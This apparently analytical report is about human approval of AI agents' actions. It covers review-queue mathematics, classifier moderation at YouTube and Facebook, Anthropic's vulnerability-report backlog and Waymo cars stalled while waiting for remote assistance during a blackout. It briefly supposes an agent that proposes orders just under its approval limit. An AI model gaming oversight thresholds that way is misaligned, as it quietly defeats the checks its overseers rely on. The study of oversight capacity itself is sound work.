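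People may bypass approval more often when they have to wait for it. Nurses can override the locked cabinets that dispense medicines and take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports that queues may encourage overrides and that non-urgent ones put patients at risk because they skip the pharmacist's check. One proposed remedy is to link each override to a medical reason, so that administrators can see why nurses need it. A company could likewise count its emergency approvals and treat a rising number as a sign that its ordinary cover is inadequate.

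### When YouTube and Facebook sent their moderators home

All these arrangements rely on a person's judgement, either at the time or beforehand. Software could stand in for the approver, as Claude Code's automated approver does. In 2020, two large companies had to try something similar at short notice.

When Covid-19 spread in spring 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent their content reviewers home and relied more on classifiers, programs that sort content into permitted and forbidden. YouTube's usual process resembled an approval gate, in which software flagged a video and a person decided whether it broke the rules. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says that human reviewers normally cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. With far fewer reviewers, the company could either flag less and leave more harmful videos up, or let the software remove videos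 that no person had checked. It chose the second option, knowing that the software would also remove some videos that broke no rules.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). YouTube called this its highest quarterly total and more than double the previous one. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported that removals for violent extremism, where the company had deliberately accepted lower accuracy, rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, and that appeals across the site rose from 166,000 to 325,000. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos after appeals, up from 41,000, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, so the share of appeals that succeeded doubled from 25% to 50%.

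Fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal, and the reinstated videos were only 1.4% of all removals. But many people whose videos were harmless may never have appealed. The true error rate could be almost anywhere between 1.4% and about 50%, which is what it would be if the unappealed removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

YouTube limited the damage by putting extra staff on appeals and mostly not issuing strikes, which are penalties against a channel, for removals that no person had reviewed. In effect, it shifted reviewers' scarce time from before the action to after it. That makes sense for videos, which can be restored, but much less sense for irreversible actions.

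At Facebook, the effect depended on the category of content. Rosen (2020) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter, up from 9.6 million in the first. Action on suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.7 million pieces to 911,000, according to Gizmodo (2020). Action on child nudity and sexual exploitation fell on Instagram but rose on Facebook. Many reviewers were working online but were still absent for these decisions because, as Rosen explained in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), they couldn't easily look at such graphic material at home with other people around.

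Facebook also lost some of its ways of noticing mistakes. It stopped estimating how often people saw violent or adult content, and it couldn't always offer appeals, so it looked at users' complaints in aggregate.

These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the moderators' absence. The companies counted their own removals, and there was no comparison group that kept its moderators. Facebook was also improving its classifiers, and Rosen attributed most of the rise in hate-speech removals to that. According to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020), those removals were still at 22.1 million in the third quarter, when some other measures were returning to pre-pandemic levels. Action on suicide content had started to decline before the absence, falling from 5 million pieces at the end of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers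 were at work until March. Facebook, now Meta, later corrected some of these counts, as its *Corrections and adjustments* shows.

A classifier could make decisions in the reviewers' absence, but not always the ones they would have made. YouTube acknowledged that it was accepting lower accuracy to maintain coverage, and Facebook said it took less action in the areas where it relied most on human reviewers.

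Classifiers have improved a great deal since. Meta (2026) reported that its newer AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that language models had replaced half of Meta's human review requests by June 2026. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of sparing reviewers the most disturbing material, the kind they couldn't handle from home in 2020.

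In November 2026 Meta said its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) gives a different account from employees, who told the Guardian about "skeleton teams" and software that misses nuance, especially outside English. One employee quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) found it much harder to reach anyone who could help with a difficult case. Meta and its employees may both be right, since a better average can hide worse results in some languages. Meta says people will keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police, so it still needs cover for those decisions.

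### Rehearsing an absence

Tests of an agent usually check whether it asks for approval at the right moments but, according to tianpan.co, not whether anyone was there to answer. A company can test that by taking the first approver off the system one afternoon, without warning the backup, and sending a realistic order that the software won't place. Some of the test orders should contain a mistake, such as an extra zero, so that a quick "approve" doesn't count as a success. Another drill should switch off the chat channel, since removing one person doesn't test for problems that would make both approvers unreachable.

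The drill should continue until somebody has dealt with the consequences. If nobody answers and the software rejects the order, the drill should also test whether anyone finds the order on Monday and resubmits it.

Drills work well for finding a wrong telephone number or a deputy whose permission has expired, which one attempt can expose, but they are a poor way to confirm the 1% gap. A chain that fails 1% of the time will pass 299 drills in a row about 5% of the time, so a company running one drill a week would need nearly six years of drills without a failure to rule out a gap that large with 95% confidence. Real requests provide this evidence much faster. AWS recommends logging when each notice went out and when the reviewer responded, and a company that keeps those times can count how many requests reached the backup, the duty manager or nobody.

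## Why review queues back up and how to keep waits short

Even when an approver is available, a request may wait behind others. In *Human-in-the-Loop Is a Queue, and Queues Have Dynamics*, Pan suggests treating approval as a service that fails when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Telephone engineers worked out the mathematics of such services about a century ago, and most of it applies to approvers.

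### Arrivals, reviews and utilisation

Suppose the purchasing company adds a third procurement manager and runs nine agents, each of which asks for approval about three times an hour. The arrival rate, $\lambda$, is then 27 requests an hour. A manager needs six minutes per request on average, so one manager's service rate, $\mu$, is ten an hour. Together the $c = 3$ managers can answer $c\mu = 30$ an hour. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by this capacity:

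$$\rho = \frac{\lambda}{c\mu} = \frac{27}{30} = 90\%$$

A tenth agent would bring utilisation to 100%. Capacity also depends on how much time managers have for approvals. At 90% utilisation, they spend almost the whole day on them, and if meetings took up half their time, they could answer only 15 requests an hour.

Little's law connects the backlog to the wait. In any queue that stays roughly stable over time, the average number of requests waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait:

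$$L = \lambda W$$

Pan applies Little's law to the whole time from request to decision. If agents make 1,200 requests a day and each decision takes four hours to arrive, an average of 200 requests are pending. The law holds even when requests arrive irregularly, so a company can use it to estimate waits by counting requests. If 27 requests arrive an hour and an average of nine are waiting, the average wait is 20 minutes. But the company can't use the law to predict how long the wait will be with a given number of approvers.

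### The Erlang C formula, worked through

For that prediction, Besanson uses a formula from telephone engineering:

$$W = \frac{P(\text{wait})}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

The top is the chance that a new request finds every approver busy, and the bottom is the spare capacity. The chance of waiting comes from the Erlang C formula, in which $a = \lambda/\mu$ is the average number of approvers kept busy:

$$P(\text{wait}) = \frac{B}{\sum_{k=0}^{c-1} a^k/k! + B}, \qquad B = \frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

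Each term in the sum is the relative weight of having exactly $k$ requests under review and at least one approver free. $B$ is the total relative weight of all cases where every approver is busy.

At 20 requests an hour, $a = 2$. The weights for zero, one and two requests are 1, 2 and 2, and $B$ is 4, so a request waits with probability 4/9, or 44%. Dividing this by the spare capacity of ten an hour gives an average wait of 0.044 hours, about 2.7 minutes. At 27 an hour, the first three weights add up to 7.3 and $B$ is 32.8, so the probability of waiting is 82%. The spare capacity is only three an hour, so the average wait is 0.27 hours, or 16 minutes.

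| Requests an hour | Utilisation | Have to wait | Average wait | Wait over ten minutes | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 44% | 2.7 min | 8% | 0.9 |
| 27 | 90% | 82% | 16 min | 50% | 7.4 |
| 29 | 97% | 94% | 56 min | 79% | 27 |

Going from 27 to 29 requests an hour adds 7% to the workload but more than triples the average wait, because spare capacity falls from three requests an hour to one. The chance of having to wait hardly changes.

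Three managers can comfortably handle 20 requests an hour. When one goes on holiday, the other two can answer exactly 20 an hour, so utilisation is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The backlog then grows without limit, because there is no spare capacity to make up for any time a manager spends idle. The growth is slow, which makes it easy to miss. Roughly a dozen requests would be waiting after eight working hours, and about twice as many after 32.

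### Why the average hides long waits

Besanson gives only the average wait, but the same assumptions also give the chance of waiting longer than any time $t$:

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = P(\text{wait}) \cdot e^{-(c\mu-\lambda)t}$$

At 27 requests an hour, the average wait is 16 minutes, but waits vary widely. About 18% of requests reach a manager immediately, around half wait more than ten minutes, 18% wait more than half an hour, and 4% wait more than an hour.

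The manager also has to finish the review before the decision window closes. If a ten-minute window covers both the wait and the review, the answer would come too late for 33% of requests at 20 an hour, 68% at 27 and 87% at 29. Besanson calls a queue ineffective when its average wait exceeds the window. That test is too lenient, because at 20 requests an hour the average wait is well within the window, yet a third of the answers come too late. The share of requests answered in time would be a better measure.

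Averages over a whole day can mislead too. Ten requests an hour in the morning and 30 in the afternoon average 20, but the afternoon runs at full utilisation. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) found a similar problem when it simulated how many transactions software would pass to human reviewers. In one data set the average was 46%, below an illustrative limit of 50%, but the workload exceeded that limit in 41% of the simulated periods.

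### Where the formula's assumptions fail

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently. If 27 requests arrived at even intervals and every review took exactly six minutes, nobody would wait. If the same 27 arrived together on the hour, the average wait would be 24 minutes and the last three would wait 48 minutes. Scheduled jobs often start on the hour, and an outside event that affects every agent at once can produce a far larger burst.

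Sometimes dependence between requests shortens the wait. If each of the nine agents stops work until it gets an answer, no more than nine requests can be pending at once, and the formula overstates the wait. This limit doesn't hold if agents turn to other tasks in the meantime, because they can then submit more requests.

The formula also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a single reviewing team whose review times can follow any distribution:

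$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+v^2}{2}\cdot \text{(mean review time)}$$

Here $v$ is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their mean. It is 1 for exponential times and 0 if every review takes equally long, so the wait in the second case is half as long. The middle factor is also approximately right for several approvers. At 27 requests an hour, the three managers' average wait would be about 8 minutes if every review took exactly six minutes. If nine reviews in ten took two minutes and the tenth took 42, the mean review time would still be six minutes, but the average wait would be roughly 40. Bursts of arrivals also increase the middle factor.

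The assumption that people work at a constant speed looks the most doubtful. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models how much work an unreliable AI should pass to people, also makes this assumption and suggests that future models let speed or accuracy fall as the backlog grows. At 27 requests an hour, the average wait would rise from 16 minutes to 83 if the average review took six and a half minutes instead of six. At six minutes and forty seconds, utilisation would reach 1. Managers might instead hurry, which would shorten the queue but make the reviews worse.

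### Telling a surge from lasting overload

Suppose 40 requests an hour arrive for two hours, ten more each hour than the managers can answer. That leaves about 20 extra requests waiting. How long they take to clear depends on the spare capacity afterwards:

$$\text{time to clear} = \frac{\text{extra backlog}}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

The queue recovers in two hours if arrivals drop back to 20 an hour, but takes nearly seven if they only drop to 27. Overtime or a borrowed colleague can handle a temporary surge like this. If arrivals stay at 40 an hour, the backlog grows by ten every hour, and one evening of overtime only delays the problem.

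A long queue looks the same in both cases, so the company should check whether the queue empties at some point each week and compare arrivals with capacity over the whole week. Agents that make 20 requests an hour around the clock produce 3,360 a week, but three managers who work 45 hours each can answer only 1,350. Utilisation would be 67% during office hours but 249% over the week, so the backlog would be larger each Monday.

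Waits can get shorter while reviewers are still overloaded. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked code changes at one company as AI increased their number. The time within which 90% of changes were finished peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes that a person had reviewed substantively, this time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the number of changes rose. The overall time fell because more changes were skipping proper review.

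### A growing backlog of AI-found software flaws

Anthropic's Claude models search open-source software for security flaws, and the company reports many of them to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. On 2 November 2026, its public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had counted 202 fixed and 2,096 reported. In eight weeks, the number of outstanding reports more than doubled and the ledger gained 15 fixes.

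Software can produce work much faster than people can finish it, whether they are maintainers handling reports of flaws or approvers reviewing agent actions. The two jobs differ in other ways, since no agent waits for a maintainer's answer and maintainers are free to ignore a report. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, which makes patching a different kind of job from a six-minute review.

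The figure of 217 understates the repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, notes that it counts only ledger entries marked "fixed". Anthropic's dashboard (2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches on 22 May (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026), and 5,087 reports in November. Between those dates, maintainers received six or seven reports for every flaw they patched.

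Some of the gap is due to delay, since many reports were only weeks old in November. Other reports will never need a fix. According to Poireault, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, checked 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Even so, the backlog looks much more like lasting overload than a temporary surge. It grew between May and November by Anthropic's own count, and some maintainers had already asked the company in May to slow down.

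Anthropic also has a review queue. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate flaws. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. It has also sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything. VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws, objects in its critical review *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's newer scanning service shifts the work of validation to maintainers. The objection seems fair even where maintainers agreed to this, because skipping the outside check lengthens their own queues.

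### More approvers or fewer requests

At 27 requests an hour, a fourth manager would cut the average wait from 16 minutes to under two. Utilisation would fall to 68%, so each manager would be free for about a third of the day. This free time keeps the waits short, but it can look like waste to anyone trying to save money.

Waits are shorter when managers share one queue. If each of the three managers had a separate queue that received nine requests an hour, the average wait would be 54 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for a shared queue, because requests would wait for one manager while another had nothing to do.

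A tool that speeds up reviews can also shorten waits, though not always. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI assistance can lower the average time per task and still lengthen the queue, because some mistakes slip through and come back later as long corrections. Suppose a tool cuts one approver's average review time from six minutes to five, corrections included. If the approver was at 90% utilisation before the tool, waits get shorter unless the tool multiplies $1+v^2$ by more than 3.6, where $v$ measures how uneven review times are. At 30% utilisation, the limit is only about 1.5. The same time saving can therefore offset more unevenness when the approver is busier.

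The company can also narrow the escalation rule so that fewer actions need approval. Cutting requests by about a quarter, from 27 an hour to 20, brings the average wait down to 2.7 minutes without hiring anyone. Some bad actions may then go ahead without reaching a manager, so it makes sense to start with the rules that produce many requests and few refusals. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) agree with AWS that low-risk, reversible actions can be left to automated policy. A narrower rule can even make oversight safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* finds that the safest rate of escalation is below 100% when reviewers' fatigue is taken into account.

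Besanson confusingly lists "tighten the predicate (escalate earlier)" among the remedies for a slow queue, while also explaining that a tighter rule sends more requests and lengthens the wait. Escalating earlier in the agent's plan would help, because the answer could then take longer without holding anything up, but escalating more often would make the queue worse.

Besanson also suggests telling agents the rules in advance, so that they propose fewer actions that need approval, and argues that halving requests this way can help a saturated queue more than extra staff. At 29 requests an hour, halving them would cut the average wait from 56 minutes to 51 seconds. That is better than adding a fourth manager, which would cut the wait to about two and a half minutes, but not as good as adding a fourth and fifth, which would cut it to 36 seconds. But an agent that knows about the €50,000 limit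 may start to propose orders just below it.

Neither remedy lasts if requests keep growing. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) models review work that grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 30% a year, either doubling the number of reviewers or halving the work once postpones overload by 2.6 years. The model describes institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work. A company decides how many agents to run, so its requests need not grow like this.

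### Deciding which requests go first

Many approval queues handle requests in order of arrival. Pan objects that a payment above the limit or an irreversible deletion may then wait behind three hundred trivial requests.

Letting a few urgent requests go first adds little to the wait for the others. Suppose three of the 27 requests an hour are urgent, and managers take the oldest urgent request first whenever they finish a review. Under the same assumptions as before, urgent requests wait 1.8 minutes on average, and the average wait for the rest rises from 16 minutes to 18. If the company labels 18 of the 27 as urgent, those wait about four minutes and the rest 41. The overall average stays at 16 minutes in both cases, because this kind of priority rule only moves waiting from some requests to others. It works well as long as few requests qualify, so the label should come from a fixed rule,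 not from the agent making the request.

A sensible rule would rank requests by how much harm a late answer would do, and then by nearest deadline among those with similar stakes. Price alone would be a poor rule, since it would put the pumps ahead of the cold-store repair. Ordering by deadline alone would put a lunch booking due in five minutes ahead of a database deletion due in twenty, and on a busy day the deletion might then miss its own deadline.

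When requests keep arriving faster than managers can review them, putting urgent requests first keeps their waits short, but the backlog of ordinary requests keeps growing. At 40 requests an hour, four of them urgent, an urgent request would still reach a manager in a little over two minutes, while the ordinary backlog would grow by ten an hour. The company would need to decide openly what happens to the requests in that backlog.

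According to KIberblick, since 26 October 2026 the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports. The project keeps its private channel for serious flaws, whose details could help attackers.

### Expiry and batching

Letting unopened requests expire shortens the queue because each withdrawal lets the requests behind it move up. At 27 requests an hour, half would wait longer than ten minutes if none expired. If the software withdraws every request that nobody has opened after ten minutes, only about 9% expire. At 40 an hour, about 27% expire. The managers can answer only 30 of those 40, so no ordering could bring that share below 25%.

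The consequences of an expired request depend on the timeout default. Pan describes teams that return expired requests to the agent, which can try again or give up. If the agent always tries again, the requests come back as new arrivals and expiry no longer shortens the queue.

Batching means reviewing similar requests together. Suppose ten of the 27 requests an hour are routine orders from established suppliers. A manager who reviews five at once might need 15 minutes instead of 30, because the contract and the budget are the same for all five. Total utilisation would fall from 90% to 73%. But the first order in each batch waits about 24 minutes for the other four to arrive, and the average order waits 12 minutes, which already exceeds a ten-minute window. Batching therefore suits only requests that can wait for an hour or more. It also tempts the manager to approve all five with one click,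 so the software should show each order separately and let the manager refuse one without refusing the others.

### Limiting what enters the queue

Naito proposes a cap on the time reviewers spend in each period, together with limits on what enters their queue. Let $K$ be the review time available per period, $A_t$ the review time that newly admitted requests need, and $Q_t$ the backlog, also measured in review time. Then

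$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\; Q_t + A_t - K)$$

If admitted work never exceeds capacity by more than a total of $B$ over any run of consecutive periods, the backlog can never exceed

$$Q_0 + B$$

where $Q_0$ is the backlog at the start. For the three managers, $K$ is 24 hours of review time per eight-hour day. If they start with two hours of work waiting and the software never lets admitted work run more than five hours ahead of capacity, the backlog stays at or below seven hours. That is about 70 requests, which the three of them could clear in two hours and twenty minutes.

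The bound follows from simple addition, so it doesn't require exponential review times or independent arrivals. But it does depend on $B$, and capping managers' hours doesn't by itself limit $B$. If more work enters than managers can finish, the backlog grows without limit even if they stay within the cap. Naito makes this point too, and adds that if demand keeps growing by a fixed percentage, the share admitted must fall towards zero.

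The bound also excludes anything still waiting to enter the queue. In Naito's design, people who submit a normal number of items of normal size go straight into the queue. Anyone who submits more, or much larger items, must first spend their own time waiting, once for each extra item. The heaviest submitters therefore bear most of the delay. Naito rejects a fee because rich submitters could pay it.

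Software measures the size of each item by counting things such as pages and claims, because judging the content would either take up reviewers' time or depend on another fallible AI. At the purchasing company, a limit based on size would mean that a department whose agents send 200 requests a day no longer delays everyone else's. But a factory in the middle of a breakdown may also send many requests, and a limit that ignores content would delay its repairs as well as its stationery orders. The company could reserve some of the managers' time for urgent requests from any department.

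Simple limits also change what people submit. Naito cites the European Patent Office, which in 2008 introduced higher fees for applications with many claims. Applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the protection just as broad. An agent limited to ten requests a day might put six purchases into one request, which would take a manager longer to check. Measuring the limit in minutes of review time would remove most of the advantage of combining purchases.

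Unlike a patent office, a company can slow the requests from its agents. Reid and colleagues recommend setting thresholds for reviewers' capacity and, when requests exceed them, adding delays, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers. A company can base the threshold on how long requests would wait. If three managers are busy with six-minute reviews, one becomes free every two minutes on average, so a request with four others ahead of it waits about ten minutes. If the ten minutes must also cover the review itself, agents should hold back new requests as soon as one or two are waiting.

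Slowing the agents moves the wait from the manager's queue to the time before an agent requests approval for a purchase. The agent can then check the price and stock just before it asks, so the manager decides on fresher information. The company should still record when the agent first needed approval, or the queue will look short even when work is late. It should also restart paused agents a few at a time so that they don't all send their requests at once.

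## The 2025 San Francisco blackout: many requests at once

Requests to an approver can also pile up when one event lowers many systems' confidence at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco while hundreds of driverless taxis were on the road. The taxis belonged to Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Both Waymo and the city later filed accounts with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state agencies that regulate driverless taxis.

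A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Waymo (2026) told the commission that the car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. This works like an approval gate, although the worker only advises and the car still drives itself.

### The afternoon in order

Some traffic lights were dark by noon, and for the first few hours Waymo's cars crossed those junctions without notable trouble. The first fire crew reached the electrical substation that caused the outage at 2:20 pm and found a Waymo car blocking traffic, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Firefighters had to move the car to let other crews in. At about 3 pm Waymo began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.

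At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections until a reply came. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 encountered a disabled Waymo car. City staff called Waymo's emergency-responder hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when help would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late.

Firefighters set out for another fire at 5:32. The city twice sent messages telling driverless-car companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car blocked Grant Avenue and held up one of the fire crews. A dispatcher who called the hotline about it was still on hold at 5:53.

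Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm and started parking its cars or sending them back to depots. Reports to the city peaked after that, between 6 and 8 pm. From about 3 to 8 pm, the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, with one call lasting 53 minutes. They spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

### Stops and cars

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of 120 seconds or more, which the commission defines as stops where a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. In a blog post three days later, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout.

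Some later accounts confused stops with cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that nearly 1,600 cars froze for at least two minutes. Neither count can be right if only 829 cars were in the area. Those cars averaged almost two long stops each, and Waymo hasn't said how many of them stopped. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, correctly reported nearly 1,600 stoppages.

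Waymo also cautions that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Ordinary congestion, other people's erratic driving, or a stationary vehicle in front caused some of them. The backlog may still have contributed to the stops behind a stationary vehicle, if that vehicle was a Waymo car waiting for an answer.

The 96% figure shows how the stops ended but not how long they lasted. At the two-minute minimum, the 1,593 stops would total 53 hours, and the true total could be many times higher. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

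The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one bus or tram was 41 minutes late. The city believes the real number of incidents was higher because its staff were too busy to record every one.

### What the backlog can explain

The backlog can't explain the car at the substation or the earliest hotline calls. The car was in the firefighters' way more than two and a half hours before requests surged. The hotline had already failed in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

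The timing fits better for the ambulance and the car on Grant Avenue, but the city's filing doesn't show that either car was waiting for a confirmation. The backlog may have delayed the ambulance further even if something else stopped the car. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline.

Suspending the service stopped new trips, but cars already out still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot, or wait for someone to fetch them. This helps explain the reports after 5:55 pm.

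### Why careful cars jammed the streets

A shared cause of requests can overwhelm the people who answer them. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, who each take a minute to answer a request. On a normal day, each moving car asks for help about once every 100 minutes, so around eight workers are busy at any time and fewer than one request in 3,000 has to wait.

Then the lights go out, and each moving car asks once every ten minutes. The workers can answer only 20 requests a minute, which is what 200 moving cars produce. The other 600 cars end up standing still. If $N$ is the number of cars, $C$ the number of answers per minute and $T$ the driving time between requests, an overloaded fleet settles at

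$$\text{time stopped per request} = \frac{N}{C} - T = \frac{800}{20} - 10 = 30 \text{ minutes}$$

| Situation | Cars | Workers | Each moving car asks every | Cars stopped at once | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 800 | 20 | 100 min | 8 | 1 min |
| Blackout | 800 | 20 | 10 min | 600 | 30 min |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 800 | 40 | 10 min | 400 | 10 min |
| Blackout, smaller fleet | 150 | 20 | 10 min | 14 | about 1 min |

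For a single car, asking a person for help is the cautious choice, because it usually takes a few seconds and might prevent a crash. In a blackout, getting an answer can take half an hour, and much of the burden falls on the people stuck behind the car. A sensible rule for when to ask would therefore take the current wait into account, but Waymo described only cars that wait until someone answers.

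Stopped cars also hold up other cars in the fleet. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the president of the firefighters' union describes lines of Waymo cars in which the first can't determine what to do and the rest "turn into paperweights".

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. That seems only partly right, because the cars were designed to ask for confirmation. Waymo said it had adopted this precaution in its early days, that the precaution had worked in smaller outages, and that it needed refining to match the current size of the fleet.

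The cars' behaviour when no answer came was also part of their design. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that if nobody answers a truck's request "for whatever reason", the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that a car that loses its connection can similarly drive on and find a place to pull over. In the blackout, though, the problem was apparently slow answers, and cars waited where they were.

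### How many people were answering

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one worker for about 43 cars. These figures date from 17 February 2026, so the number on duty during the blackout may have been different. Two weeks after publishing the figures, Waymo declined to give the hearing its ratio of remote workers to cars.

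Seventy people should have been able to handle the average load. If the cars crossed 7,000 dark signals in the six hours before the suspension, that was about 19 a minute, so about 19 workers would have been enough even if every crossing had needed a one-minute answer. But if all 7,000 crossings had fallen within a single hour, 117 workers would have been needed.

So the requests must have been bunched together, taken longer to answer, or reached only some of the staff. The last is quite possible, because Waymo matches each request with a worker certified for that type, and the same workers serve other cities. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests, so outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most.

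### Noticing a surge early

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Counting one type of request separately makes such an alert far more sensitive. Suppose a fleet normally sends 200 requests every five minutes, four of them about dark signals. If requests about dark signals rise tenfold to 40, the total rises by only 18%, which a busy evening could also cause.

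An alarm set at 15 dark-signal requests in five minutes would detect this surge in about two minutes. If ordinary requests arrive independently, the alarm would go off by chance about twice a year.

In December, Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after requests rose. An alarm triggered by that rise could have saved much of that time if someone on duty had the authority to act on it. Waymo had detected dark traffic signals at noon, five hours before the surge, so an alarm based on the number of dark signals could have given the company most of the afternoon to prepare.

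### One answer for many cars

When hundreds of cars send the same request, a person can answer it once for all of them. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. Wang reported that a company manager told the March hearing that cars at traffic lights that are out then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

If such an instruction brought requests in the invented fleet back to one per car every 100 minutes, only about eight cars would be stopped at any time. Doubling the staff instead would still leave 400 cars stopped.

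A purchasing department could do the same. If a supplier raises its prices by 3% and every agent asks whether to accept, a manager can accept the increase once, for all orders from that supplier until Friday. The manager is then deciding the question the orders have in common, rather than approving a batch with one click. An order that also has an unusual quantity should still go to a person.

A regional instruction can repeat one wrong answer at every junction it covers. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treated such a junction as a four-way stop could ignore an officer's signal. If the instruction were wrong at one crossing in 500, cars would make 14 mistakes in 7,000 crossings. Like any standing permission, it therefore needs limits, an expiry time and a list of exceptions that still require a request. It would also be wise to try it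 on a few cars before sending it to the rest.

### Which car to free first

Waymo told the hearing that it was creating a form of triage to sort problems by urgency. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Smith calls this speculation about Waymo but says the weakness exists across the industry.

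Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from the blackout. Suppose three cars are stopped in a line, and the second one asked for help first. If workers answer requests in the order they arrive, they spend a minute on a car that can't move. That car may have to ask again once the one in front has gone, because the junction has changed.

Workers need to free any car in the way of an ambulance or fire engine first, then the front car. So the software has to track which cars are blocking which, and the hotline has to be able to move a request to the front of the queue. Reserving some staff for the hotline would also help, so that a surge of questions from cars can't leave dispatchers on hold.

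### Drills that match the fleet

San Francisco asked the commission to require emergency plans suited to the size of each company's fleet. Companies would test these plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. They would also update the plans as their fleets grow.

Fleet size matters because overload starts suddenly. In the invented blackout, 20 workers can easily look after 150 cars, so a drill at that size would go well. Overload starts at about 220 cars, and beyond that almost every extra car leaves one more standing still. Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 by August 2026, according to The Star, so a drill from early 2025 would be a poor guide to how the 2026 fleet would cope.

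A company can run such a drill without blocking real streets. Waymo already trains remote staff with recordings of real events, so it could replay the requests of 20 December, multiply them to match the current fleet, and measure how long the answers take. A realistic version would also simulate emergency calls to the hotline and the loss of a depot. The most useful results would be the time until someone sends a regional instruction and the longest time a dispatcher spends on hold.

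### If the cars stop asking

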